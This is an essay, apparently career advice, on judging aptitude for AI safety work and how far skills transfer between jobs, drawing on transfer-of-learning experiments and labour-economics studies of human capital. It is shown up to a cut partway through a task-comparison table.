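A person who has chosen a path gets much of her feedback from job applications, and this feedback is harder to interpret. Suppose Ellen thinks there is a 50% chance that she is strong enough for a certain kind of AI safety job. Suppose a strong candidate gets an offer from 10% of her applications, and a weak one from 1%. These numbers are invented, but employers in the field are selective. Ellen should lower her estimate to about 48% after one rejection, 41% after four, and 28% after ten. A rejection from an organisation that turned everyone away because it had lost its funding should not change her estimate.

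Now suppose she spends a year managing a project under someone who gives good reviews to 80% of strong managers and 30% of weak ones. One bad review should lower her estimate of the chance that she is a strong manager from 50% to about 22%. It would probably also come with reasons, so she would have some idea of what to fix.

Selection can be erratic even for a good candidate. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) described spending about 60 hours applying to seven research programmes. MATS, which had reportedly accepted about 8% of applicants, rejected yeedrag despite a perfect score on its coding test. ERA, another fellowship, made an offer, although yeedrag believed only about 1% of its applicants received one. SPAR sent a rejection by mistake, which came to light only because two mentors got in touch to ask about it. Astra, a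 fellowship at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, made an offer after an interview that yeedrag thought had gone horribly. This is one person's experience, and some of the variation probably reflects differences in what the programmes and mentors wanted. Still, an applicant who had tried only MATS could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about their aptitude.

The path-first candidate does have some advantages. A job offer is strong evidence, and with the invented numbers above it would raise Ellen's estimate from 50% to 91%. 80,000 Hours recommends applying to lots of jobs as an experiment, because employers have seen many people succeed and fail at the work and are usually the best judges of who will do well.

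Some applications are also useful tests even if they don't lead to an offer. When applying to Astra, yeedrag had five hours to take an unfamiliar research topic, form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. This is close to a weekend project designed by someone else. Ellen could keep her job and apply for two or three roles whose work tests resemble the work she is considering. She could note how far she gets each time and whether she enjoyed the tasks.

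## Judging how far a skill carries over to different work

Suppose Ellen's tests go well, and the colleagues she most admires say they would choose her to run their next project. She has learned that she is good at running projects in a hospital, with people she has known for six years. A team that studies AI models also needs someone to run its projects, but she would be working with strangers whose work she doesn't yet understand. How much of her skill would still be useful?

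Psychologists use the term "transfer" for the effect of practising one task on how well a person does another. Near transfer is improvement on tasks similar to those practised, as when a nurse who has mastered one hospital's record system quickly picks up another's. Far transfer is improvement on dissimilar tasks, such as the better budget planning that a chess player might hope to gain from chess.

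*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) replaces the single scale with nine dimensions, because two tasks can be alike in some ways and unlike in others. The first three dimensions in the table below cover content, or what the person has learned. The other six cover context, or where and when she learned it and later uses it. The right-hand column applies each dimension to Ellen's possible move.

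| Dimension | What to ask | Ellen's move to an AI research team |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Is it a fixed routine or a general principle? | Her form for reporting delays is a routine. "Agree who decides before work starts" is a principle. |
| Performance change | Should she become faster, more accurate, or different in approach? | Mostly her approach |
| Memory demands | Will someone tell her which skill to use? | Sometimes |
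| Knowledge domain | Is the subject the same? | No |
| Physical context | Is the place similar? | An office instead of a hospital |
| Temporal context | How long ago did she last use the skill? | Last week |
| Functional context | Is the purpose similar? | Yes, both are paid work |
| Social context | Will she work alone or with others? | With others in both |
| Modality | Does the work take the same form? | More long documents, fewer meetings |

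Ellen's move is near on about half of these and far on subject matter. Barnett and Ceci thought it was a mistake to look for a single figure for the size of far transfer, because studies that claim to measure it differ along so many dimensions. They found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but nobody had tested the conditions that matter for many of the important questions.

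### Transfer through shared elements

Many teachers once believed that any hard mental exercise strengthened general powers such as attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901) by having six people estimate the areas of paper rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular shapes. The six then practised on rectangles alone, checking the true area after each guess, until they had improved a good deal. Finally, they estimated the original pieces again.

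The six people's average error on rectangles of the shape they had practised fell from about 14 square centimetres to 7. On other shapes of the same size, it fell only from about 18 to 14, and two of the six got worse. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves performance on another only where the two tasks have identical elements.

One person, whom Thorndike and Woodworth called Be., did much better than the rest. Be.'s average error on the unfamiliar shapes dropped from 28 to about 5. During practice, Be. had noticed a tendency to guess too low, and from then on corrected for it with every shape. They counted this habit as an identical element because it was useful in both tasks. A project manager's knowledge of her own errors may carry over in the same way. If Ellen has learned that she always allows too little time for approvals, she can add a month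 to any plan that needs a signature, whether from a surgeon or a research director.

In another set of experiments, Thorndike and Woodworth had people mark particular kinds of words on printed pages. One man practiced marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, became 30% faster and halved his errors. When he then marked other parts of speech, he was only 4% faster than before the training, and his errors rose from 15 to 50. Eight people who had no training became 5% to 14% faster on three similar tests just by taking them twice.

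Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that their experiments were small and rough. They also measured how well people did the second task straight away, and pointed out that practice on the first might instead help someone improve faster at the second. For a career, faster improvement could matter more. A manager who struggles in her first month at a new organisation and is excellent by her fourth may owe a lot to her earlier job, although a test in her first week would not have shown this.

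Chess offers a more recent example of how specific expertise can be. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed three players a board for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the position from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good club player about eight and a beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

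Chase and Simon thought the chess master's memory was no better in general, but that he had spent years learning familiar groups of pieces and could store each group as one item. Earlier research had shown that masters consider about as many possible moves as weaker players do, or even fewer, but choose better ones to consider. The main result has held up well, although the experiment had only one player at each level, and later work with more players found that strong players do keep a small advantage on randomly arranged boards.

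Much professional judgement probably depends partly on knowledge of a particular field. After six years, Ellen can glance at a plan for a new ward system and see that the pharmacy will delay it. Part of this skill is knowledge of hospital pharmacies, though she may think of it as a general talent for spotting delays. She would have to look at many research plans before she could do the same with experiments.

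### Can practice improve general ability?

Far transfer would be much easier to get if some kind of training made people better at thinking in general. Researchers have tried chess and music lessons, video games, and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results in a second-order meta-analysis, which pools meta-analyses as a meta-analysis pools single studies. It covered 332 samples and almost 22,000 people.

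They measured the effect of training roughly as

g = (gain of the trained group − gain of the control group) ÷ standard deviation before training

with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0 means that the trained group improved no more than the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.3 puts the average trained person ahead of about 62% of the control group.

People who know they are getting special training may try harder on the final test than a control group that only fills in questionnaires, which could make the training look more effective than it is. Sala and colleagues therefore ran separate analyses of studies with an active control group, whose members also did something engaging and mentally demanding. They also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones.

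Near transfer shrank under both checks but did not disappear. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.30 before the checks, by 0.24 against active control groups, and by 0.19 after a further correction for publication bias. Far transfer, such as better reasoning or language after memory training or chess, was small to begin with and averaged zero after both checks, with no sign that one programme or age group did better than another. Sala and Gobet's *Cognitive Training Does Not Enhance General Cognition* likewise reports minimal effects on general ability across every kind of training it reviewed.

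The early results looked so promising partly because the studies were small. The typical study had two groups of about 20 people, but it would have needed about 175 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30.

Sala and colleagues call the failure of skills to generalise an "invariant of human cognition", which seems stronger than their data support. The training they examined mostly aimed at general mental abilities, the tests came immediately afterwards, and nobody measured job performance. Their results are a very good reason not to take up chess to become a better strategist. They are weaker evidence about whether six years of managing hospital projects would help someone manage research projects, because the two jobs share many tasks. Sala and colleagues expect learning to carry over between related subjects, such as from analytic geometry to calculus, but they also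 cite studies in which experts did noticeably worse when they moved to another part of their own field.

### Knowing a solution and failing to use it

Even when two problems have the same solution, people who know it often don't think of using it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a puzzle about a doctor who can't operate on a stomach tumour and wants to destroy it with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue around it, and weak rays would do nothing to the tumour. Hardly anyone comes up with the best answer unaided, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet.

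Some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress before they saw the puzzle. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. When Gick and Holyoak let ten students reread this story and told them to use it as a hint, all ten found the doctor's solution, compared with none of ten students who hadn't read the story.

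In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones for what they were told was a memory test. After a short break, they got the doctor's puzzle. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 of the 12 solved it. Only three of the other 15 solved it, and two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. The two groups remembered the general's story equally well.

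In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment and again found that a hint made students significantly more likely to use the story. Without a hint, the success rate varies with the set-up. For example, when students had memorised only the general's story, about 40% solved the puzzle unprompted. Holyoak and Koh's *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (1987) gives typical success rates of about 75% with a hint, 30% without one, and 10% for people who never saw a similar story.

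Old solutions can also get in the way. Gick and Holyoak gave another ten students a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight suggested operating on the patient, which the puzzle rules out, compared with five of the ten who had read no story. With groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. In a larger experiment, students who had read the helpful version came up with about 1.2 other ideas on average, compared with 2.1 for students who had read nothing. Similarly, if daily progress meetings rescued an experienced manager's last three projects, she may call daily meetings for a research team that needs long stretches without interruption.

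Someone who changes jobs gets more hints than these students did. An organisation that hires Ellen to run its projects has already told her which of her skills it wants. She is more likely to overlook lessons that nobody asks her for. At the hospital, she may have learned that people agree to a new system in meetings and then keep using the old one. If researchers do this with a new safety checklist, nobody will tell her that it is the same problem.

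### What helps people carry a lesson further

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, found that students were much better at applying a solution after comparing two stories that shared it. A single story remained hard to use even if students summarised it, read a statement of its principle or saw a diagram. Students given two stories described what they had in common, and those who described the underlying idea well were more likely to solve the doctor's puzzle.

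Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether the comparison itself mattered. They gave students the story of the general and one about a fire chief who has people surround a fire and throw buckets of water on it all at once. Without a hint, 47% of the students who wrote down how the stories were alike solved the doctor's puzzle, versus 16% of those who read both stories but didn't compare them.

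The benefit was easily lost in a second experiment, in which Catrambone and Holyoak had students spend half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before the puzzle, or come back a week later to a different room. Between 6% and 11% of each group solved it unprompted, about the same as people who had read nothing. When told to use the stories, 58% to 71% solved it after half an hour and 38% to 47% after a week. So many of them still remembered the solution, but a change of setting was enough to stop them thinking of it.

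Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got unprompted transfer after a week and a change of setting. They used three stories instead of two, asked detailed questions that directed students to the important features, and reworded the puzzle slightly to bring out what it shared with the stories. A person can find extra examples and ask herself such questions, but she can't count on a new employer to describe its problems in helpful words.

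A visible resemblance between the old problem and the new one also helps. Holyoak and Koh chose psychology students whose textbook explained the doctor's puzzle, and three to seven days later asked them how to mend a filament inside a sealed light bulb with a laser. A strong beam would break the glass. Without any hint, 81% of these students suggested using several weak lasers, and most of the rest hadn't learned the doctor's solution in the first place. Among students who had used other textbooks, 10% suggested it. A laser is far more like an X-ray than an army is, which probably reminded students of the doctor's puzzle.

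Explicit rules can carry over too. Catrambone and Holyoak cite experiments in which people who learned abstract rules of statistics or algebra, together with worked examples, often applied them to new problems without prompting. Comparing cases has also helped people learn a skill closer to office work. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught negotiation strategies to novices, and those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately.

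Most of the people in these experiments were students who had spent an hour or less on the material. A manager with ten years of varied projects has many more examples to compare and may carry over more of what she learned. But the experiments give some reason to doubt that she will do so automatically. Ten years of nearly identical projects would give her few useful comparisons, and varied projects might not give her many more if she never thought about them afterwards.

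### Transfer or selection?

Many people do well in one field and then in another. A founder sells a software company and goes on to run a good charity, or a physicist becomes an excellent AI researcher. Their later success doesn't show that the first career prepared them for the second, because they may have been able enough to do just as well without it.

Thorndike and Woodworth recognised in 1901 that if people who are good at one task tend to be good at another, practice at the first may have improved the second, or the same people may have been born with a talent for both. Sala and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation for people who excel in several fields, citing research suggesting that people with high cognitive ability learn faster than others in any field.

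Selection alone can make skills seem to carry over from one job to another. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 are very able and have an 80% chance of succeeding in any job, while the other 80 have a 20% chance. Nobody learns anything in one job that helps in the next. On average, 32 people succeed in their first job, 16 of them able and 16 not. If everyone then moves to a second job, half of those 32 succeed again, compared with about 24% of the 68 who failed in their first job. People who succeeded in the first job are therefore about twice as likely to succeed in the second.

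A good record predicts good work under either explanation, so an employer choosing between two candidates may not care which is right. But it should matter a great deal to someone deciding how to spend the next five years. If Ellen's hospital work is building skills she will use later, another three years there could be worthwhile. If it has mainly shown that she is capable and organised, which she has known for some time, another three years will add little.

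This is a weakness in the usual evidence for building aptitudes. Neither Karnofsky's examples of successful people nor stories about people who chose a path early and did well can separate the two explanations. Separating them requires something like the training experiments, in which researchers compare people who got the practice with similar people who didn't.

Ellen can roughly check how much she has learned by comparing a project she ran in her first year with a recent one. If she planned the first one about as well, her later success may come more from natural ability and her colleagues' greater trust in her. If she now avoids specific mistakes she used to make, she has learned something, and she can ask whether people also make those mistakes outside hospitals.

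### How much transfer the aptitude-first approach needs

Karnofsky's version of the aptitude-first approach relies mostly on transfer between tasks of the same kind, since he tells a future manager to manage and a future writer to write. The training experiments count heavily against a much more ambitious version, which would hold that any demanding work builds general excellence that a person can later apply to AI safety.

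How far a skill carries over depends on the aptitude. Software engineers use many of the same languages and methods at every employer. Karnofsky's advice that communicators choose an audience first makes sense if their knowledge of that audience carries over. A former army officer who writes about procurement and later about AI, for example, is still writing for soldiers and defence officials. Someone who stays in one government institution avoids much of the problem of transferring skills, because she will already know its rules when AI becomes important there.

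Research looks harder. Predicting markets and answering questions about AI both involve weighing conflicting evidence and admitting mistakes, and these habits may carry over, as Be.'s correction did. But if expert judgement relies on thousands of familiar patterns, as it seems to in chess, then someone who has spent a decade on bond markets will have to learn a new set. That person would benefit from reading and writing about AI long before changing jobs.

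Imperfect transfer can be good enough when the outside job offers more practice. Suppose Ellen could take a junior post at an AI safety organisation, where she would spend ten hours a week running shared projects and the rest booking rooms and taking minutes. At the hospital she runs projects for 25 hours a week, so it is the better place to learn management if an hour of practice there is worth more than 40% of an hour at the AI organisation. If the AI organisation offered her 20 hours a week, the hospital hour would have to be worth more than 80%, which is a lot to expect. These figures are invented, and the comparison somewhat overstates the case for the hospital because it leaves out what she would learn about AI safety by working in it.

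### Counting shared tasks

Ellen can better guess how far her skills will carry over to a particular job by breaking it into tasks than by relying on job titles or skill names. Thorndike and Woodworth warned that a single word such as "attention" covers many separate abilities, and the same is surely true of "stakeholder management". At the hospital it might mean persuading senior doctors to attend training, while at a research organisation it might mean telling a funder that an experiment has failed.

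She should start by listing the new job's tasks. An advertisement will include only some of them, so she also needs to ask someone who does the work how they spent the last two weeks. For each task, she writes down the hours it takes and what a person has to notice, know and do. Then she scores it 1 if she already does nearly the same thing, 0.5 if she does part of it, and 0 if it would be new. To score a task 1, she should be able to name a recent occasion when she did it well.

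Here is an invented example for a job managing projects at an AI safety research organisation. In the last column, the applicant has first spent two years at a medical technology company, the kind of move Karnofsky's advice would suggest.

| Task in the new job | Hours a week | Score now | Score after two years at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting several teams to meet a deadline | 12 | 1 | 1 |
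| Writing updates for people who aren't specialists | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Hiring and training new staff | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Deciding with researchers which late experiments to drop | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Budgeting for computing | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the hours by the scores and adding the results gives 24 out of 40 hours now (60%) and 32 out of 40 after the two years (80%). Most of the gain comes from working with engineers, since she would have to help them decide which features to drop when a product was late. If the company only had her install finished software in hospitals, the job would add little to her score, however fast the company was growing.

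The total is a rough guide to how much Ellen would have to learn, but it doesn't predict how well she would do. One task can also matter more than its share of the hours. If the organisation's last project manager left because she couldn't follow arguments about experiments, Ellen's zero in that row matters more than the rest of the table. Ellen should work on that task first, perhaps by asking a researcher to show her an old plan and explain why the team dropped half of it.

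Conditions can differ even where the tasks match. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that someone can perform well in training and later fall short in daily work because the stress, the way people deal with one another, or the written and unwritten rules are different. Ellen could go through the tasks she scored as 1 and ask what made them possible at the hospital. Perhaps departments met her deadlines because the chief executive insisted on it. If nobody at the research organisation has that kind of authority, the first row should be 0.5, which lowers her present total from 60% to 45%.

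Before she leaves, she can also make her experience easier to use elsewhere. She might take three projects that differed as much as possible, write down what went wrong in each, and look for a common cause. She should describe that cause without hospital terms. "We didn't ask the people who would have to do extra work" is much easier to apply to an AI laboratory than "The pharmacy wasn't consulted about the new prescribing screen." She could reread her description at the start of her first project there.

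## Judging how much experience survives a change of job

Ellen can use her table of shared tasks to estimate roughly how much she would have to learn in a new job, but not what her six years at the hospital are worth to another employer. Some of what she learned there is useful anywhere that people run projects, but some, such as knowing which surgeon will quietly ignore a new system, is useful only at that hospital. Labour economists have argued about this split since the 1960s, mostly by studying how pay changes when people change jobs.

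In *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), the economist Gary Becker distinguished general from firm-specific human capital. General human capital is skill that raises a worker's output at many employers, such as Ellen's ability to write a realistic schedule. Firm-specific human capital, such as her knowledge of which forms the finance office will accept, raises her output only at her current employer.

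Becker used the distinction to explain who pays for training. A hospital that pays to teach Ellen a general skill may lose her to a rival that didn't pay for the training and offers a higher salary. So the hospital will want her to bear the cost, perhaps by accepting lower pay while she learns. It is more willing to pay for a firm-specific skill, because rivals have no use for it.

Later economists added categories of skills that fall in between. A nurse's occupation-specific human capital keeps its value when she moves to another hospital but not when she becomes a teacher. Industry-specific human capital is what a hospital accountant knows about health care that a bank accountant doesn't.

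### Lazear's skill weights

Many studies had found that a year with the same employer raised pay by nearly as much as a year of general work experience. In *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (2003; journal version 2009), Lazear found this hard to believe. The usual examples of firm-specific skill are knowing where the restrooms are and whom to ask to get something done, and he doubted these could be worth as much as everything else a person learns at work.

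He suggested that nearly all skills are general, but that employers want them in different proportions. His example was a small Silicon Valley tax software company whose managers had to know some tax law, economics and programming. Many other firms wanted each of these skills, but hardly any wanted all three in the same proportions, so a manager who left would probably end up in a job that used only part of what he knew.

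In the simplest version of the model, a worker has a level A of one skill and a level B of another, and her value to an employer is

value = λA + (1 − λ)B

where λ is the weight that the employer puts on skill A. Suppose the skills are management and technical knowledge. The hospital gives management a weight of 0.8 and technical knowledge 0.2, while an AI research team gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The table compares Ellen with two invented colleagues who have spent the same total effort on learning.

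| Worker | Management | Technical knowledge | Value to the hospital | Value to the research team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Sam | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Priya | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

Ellen is the best of the three at the hospital and the worst on the research team, though her skills are the same in both places. If m is the chance that she will have to move, her expected value is 7.2 − 2m. Sam's is always 6, which is higher than hers if m is above 60%. Priya has prepared for the research team. If she doesn't get in, she has to stay at the hospital, where she is less valuable than either of the others. Her expected value is higher than Sam's only if her chance of getting in is above 60%.

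Lazear's workers choose what to learn with this in mind. If learning gets harder at a steady rate as a skill improves, the share of her effort that a worker should put into management is

pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ̄

where p is her chance of staying, λ₁ is her present employer's weight on management, and λ̄ is the average weight at the places she might move to. Suppose that average is 0.5. Someone with a 90% chance of staying at the hospital should put 77% of her effort into management, and someone with a 30% chance should put in 59%. Lazear pointed out an odd consequence. A worker who is almost certain to leave will have trained for the wider market, so on average she gains from losing her job.

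Someone who changes jobs also tends to lose less when there are more employers to choose from. Suppose a second research team wants Ellen and gives management a weight of 0.6. She would be worth 6.4 there, so she would lose 0.8 by moving instead of 2, and specialising in management would beat Sam's even mix however likely she was to move. AI safety has few employers, so it is closer to what Lazear calls a thin market, where suitable offers are scarce. He also expected new industries to want unusual mixtures of skills. Both are reasons to expect that someone who prepares for one AI safety job, and doesn't get it or later loses it, will have trouble finding another that uses everything she learned.

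In the model, an employer that needs an unusual mixture of skills has a reason to pay for general training. If a research organisation needs a manager who can follow machine learning papers, and few competitors want that combination, it can pay for Ellen's course without much fear of losing her to another employer. A small charity may not have the money to do this.

Lazear showed in a simulation that differences in how firms weight skills could be enough to explain the pay puzzle he began with. His model contained no skills unique to one firm. Even so, when firms put all their weight on one skill or the other and workers had a 90% chance of staying, the gain in pay from staying with an employer was about nine-tenths of the gain from general experience. With milder differences between firms and a 30% chance of staying, it was a tenth of that gain. The simulation doesn't show how much the weights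 vary between real firms.

The formula also lets a strength make up for any weakness. A worker with 10 for management and 0 for technical knowledge still scores 3 for the research team, though in practice she might be no use to it.

### Employer, industry or occupation?

Pay gives some evidence about which skills carry over to a new job. The most useful cases are displaced workers, who lost their jobs because their employer closed or cut staff. People who choose to leave have often found something better, so their pay would understate the loss from changing jobs.

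Derek Neal (1995), in *Industry-Specific Human Capital*, used surveys of displaced workers in the United States to compare people who found new jobs in their old industry with people who left it. Those who left lost more pay, and the loss was largest for those with long experience. Among those who stayed, each year at the lost job was associated with higher pay at the new one, by about as much as a year with a current employer is for workers in general. This suggests that the skills they learned in those years were not mainly firm-specific, since a new employer would have little reason to pay for skills useful only at the old firm.

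*Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile*, which uses two long-running American surveys, supports the same conclusion. In an earlier study, the estimated wage gain from ten years with one employer was about 25%. That gain almost vanished once the analysis also included a worker's years in the industry, although the result varied somewhat between occupations.

The apparent value of experience in an industry may really come from experience in an occupation. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, found that five years in an occupation went with pay 12% to 20% higher, other things being equal. After they allowed for this, years with the employer or in the industry made relatively little difference. People often describe the same job differently from one survey to the next, which makes them appear to change occupation. An earlier version of the study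 therefore relied on newly released files in which the survey's staff had recoded past occupations and industries. Kredler (2007), in *Kambourov & Manovskii (2005)*, a set of slides on another draft, gives a simple comparison from surveys of displaced workers, in which those who changed occupation earned 18% less in their new jobs and those who kept their occupation earned 6% less.

Sullivan (2010), in *Empirical evidence on occupation and industry specific human capital*, found that experience in an occupation and experience in an industry both matter, and that the balance between them varies widely. Craft workers' skills were mostly tied to their occupation, and five years in it raised their pay by 14%. A bookkeeper at a building firm who becomes a bookkeeper at an AI safety charity can probably still use most of what she knows, since it concerns bookkeeping. A sales manager at a drug company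 may know more about doctors than about selling, so less of his knowledge may be useful in a sales job in another industry.

All these figures are less certain than they look. Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026), in *Returns to Tenure*, compared 47 studies and found that estimates of the pay gain from ten years with one employer ranged from about zero to nearly 30%. One reason is that people stay longer in jobs that suit them, and those jobs tend to pay better, so long service can appear to raise pay even if people learn nothing from it. They also tested several methods on payroll records covering about 154,000 spells of full-time employment at British companies. A simple comparison gave the steepest rise in pay, and a common method of correcting for good matches cut it to a little under 7% after ten years. Other errors make the estimates too low. For example, a growing firm may raise everyone's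 pay while hiring many newcomers, which links high pay with short service.

Theodoropoulos and Singleton conclude that there is no single true figure. Still, workers appear to lose more by changing their line of work than by changing employers. This pattern looks more reliable than any of the percentages because several different methods produce it.

### Measuring the distance between occupations

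An occupation's name is a crude guide to what people in it do. A carpenter changes occupation whether he becomes a cabinet maker or a baker, but he can use much more of what he knows as a cabinet maker. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson scored American jobs on four basic skills. They found that displaced workers' losses were more closely tied to a change in their mix of skills than to a change in the official code for their occupation or industry.

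Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, turned this into a measure of distance. They took German surveys that asked about 30,000 employees at a time which of 19 tasks they did at work, including repairing, selling, teaching and planning. For each of 64 occupations, they worked out the share of workers who did each task. The distance between two occupations is then

distance = 1 − Σqⱼrⱼ ÷ √(Σqⱼ² × Σrⱼ²)

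where qⱼ is the share of workers doing task j in the old occupation and rⱼ is the share in the new one. A distance of 0 means that the two occupations combine tasks in the same proportions, and 1 means that they have no tasks in common. The average was 0.24. Paper processing and printing were the closest pair, at 0.002, and banking and unskilled construction work were the furthest apart.

Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with the job histories of more than 100,000 West German men between 1975 and 2001. A year in the old occupation counted in the new one as roughly one year minus the distance, so six years in an occupation at a distance of 0.25 would count as four and a half.

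The men moved to similar occupations much more often than they would have by chance. Their old pay also predicted their new pay better when the two occupations were similar. Among university graduates, the correlation between old and new pay was 0.37 for the most similar tenth of moves and about 0.15 for the least similar tenth.

Gathmann and Schönberg estimated the cost of changing occupation by studying men whose workplaces had closed. They calculated that a graduate who lost his job after ten years in an occupation would take a pay cut of 12.3% if he found fairly similar work, and 30.1% if he had to move to a very different occupation. These are probably underestimates, since they leave out the chance that the new tasks suit him less well. By the same estimates, task-specific skill accounted for about 40% of the growth in a graduate's pay over his first ten years of work, general experience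 for 46%, and occupation-specific skill for only 14%. In the version published in 2010, task-specific skill accounts for up to 52%.

These men could carry most of the skill they were paid for into another occupation if the work was similar, which is fairly good news for someone building an aptitude. The result is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that ten years of success in one kind of work will count for much in a very different kind.

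### When performance falls after a move

Pay measures how well people work only indirectly, but a few studies have looked at the work itself. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. All of them had appeared in a magazine's annual ranking, based on professional investors' scores for things like earnings forecasts and written reports. Analysts who changed banks usually stayed in New York, covered the same industry and served the same clients, so their performance should have been about as portable as anyone's. Of the people Groysberg and colleagues interviewed on Wall Street, 85% thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank.

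Yet 46% of the analysts did poorly in the year after a move. Performance dropped by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered five years later. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that his old assistant could have found in under an hour.

The drop in performance was largest for analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years and then caught up with analysts who had stayed. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a later paper on star analysts, reports no significant decline among those who moved to a better-equipped bank or brought teammates with them.

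Some of the decline may be due to luck, because banks like to hire analysts who have just had a very good year, and the next year will often be worse wherever they work. But analysts who moved to better banks should then have declined too, unless those banks were unusually good at choosing whom to hire. The ranking also depends partly on popularity, so a weaker sales team could lower an analyst's position without making her analysis any worse.

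In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano (2006) avoided the problem of who chooses to move by studying heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals during the same period. They compared patients' outcomes, adjusting for how ill the patients had been. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved when they had recently done more operations there, but more operations elsewhere made no significant difference. They also found some preliminary evidence that surgeons gained from getting to know a particular hospital's staff and equipment.

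Their result is easy to exaggerate, because the study concerns only the benefit of some extra practice. The surgeons already knew how to operate on a heart, and they took that knowledge to every hospital. Most of a skill may be portable even if most of the latest improvement isn't. The same may be true of Ellen after six years. She probably learned to run projects in her first two years, and in the last two she may have learned mainly how to run them at this hospital.

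An AI safety organisation with 12 staff may have no finance department, lawyers or IT support, which would leave her in the same position as the analyst who left Merrill Lynch. If a trusted colleague also wants to work in the field, applying together may be worth the awkwardness.

### General skills underneath specialised ones

General and specialised skills are often stages of learning, although so far they have seemed to compete for the same hours. Hosseinioun and colleagues (2025), in *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, used American survey data on the skills that different occupations require to look for pairs in which one skill seemed to depend on the other.

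If 95% of the occupations that require programming also required mathematics, but only 30% of those that require mathematics also required programming, that would suggest that programming builds on mathematics and not the reverse. These percentages are invented, but Hosseinioun and colleagues found that many advanced skills do build on broader ones in this way, while other specialised skills are more or less independent. Across the 70 million job changes they examined, careers tended to follow the same order. Specialised skills that built on broader ones were associated with higher pay and longer education.

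The direction of dependence between skills is inferred from what occupations require. Nobody randomly assigned people to learn mathematics before programming, and employers may ask for both because the same people tend to have both. Still, the inference fits ordinary experience. It is also consistent with the laboratory evidence against training general mental ability, because mathematics gives programmers specific knowledge to use, whereas chess was supposed to make people cleverer at everything.

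If the pattern holds, some disagreements over the aptitude-first and path-first approaches are about when to specialise. A student who writes badly and can't read a graph will need to fix both before she can do much in AI policy, so she loses little by starting with those skills, even if she has already chosen the path. Ellen has had her general skills for years, so another year spent on them would do less for her than a year of learning how AI research works.

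### What pay leaves out

A fall in pay can have causes other than lost skill. *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?*, a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that theories of skill and of the match between worker and job explain a good deal of the fall, but it can't rule out other explanations. For example, some employers pay long-serving staff more than they could earn elsewhere, to encourage them to stay and work hard. A worker who loses such a job loses the extra pay, even if she is just as good at her next one.

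Pay is an even worse guide to how much good someone does. A charity that would use all of Ellen's skills may offer her 30% less than the hospital because its donors can't afford more, while an AI company might double her salary for work that does nothing for safety. In Karnofsky's formula, pay is some evidence of E, her effectiveness, but almost no evidence of S, the good that each unit of effectiveness does.

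We can at least use the German figures to estimate how large S would have to be for a person to break even after changing jobs. Suppose, very crudely, that her effectiveness falls by the same percentage as the graduates' pay. Each unit of her work would then have to do 1.14 times as much good as before if she moved to similar work, and 1.43 times as much if she made a very distant move. Anyone who thinks AI safety is far more important than her present work will put S well above both figures.

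But this assumes that she gets the job, and that the good she does is proportional to her effectiveness. If Karnofsky is right about how much more good outstanding people do, a 30% loss could take someone from outstanding to competent and remove most of her impact. The pay studies can't settle this, because they describe averages among ordinary workers.

### Ellen's distance from a research team

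Ellen can apply the German formula to a job she is considering. The shares below are invented, and a real version would need answers from several people in each job. The last column is for comparison.

| Task | Hospital project managers | Project managers on AI research teams | Machine learning engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating people | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Writing for non-specialists | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
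| Budgeting | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Training staff | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Interpreting data or experiments | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Programming | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

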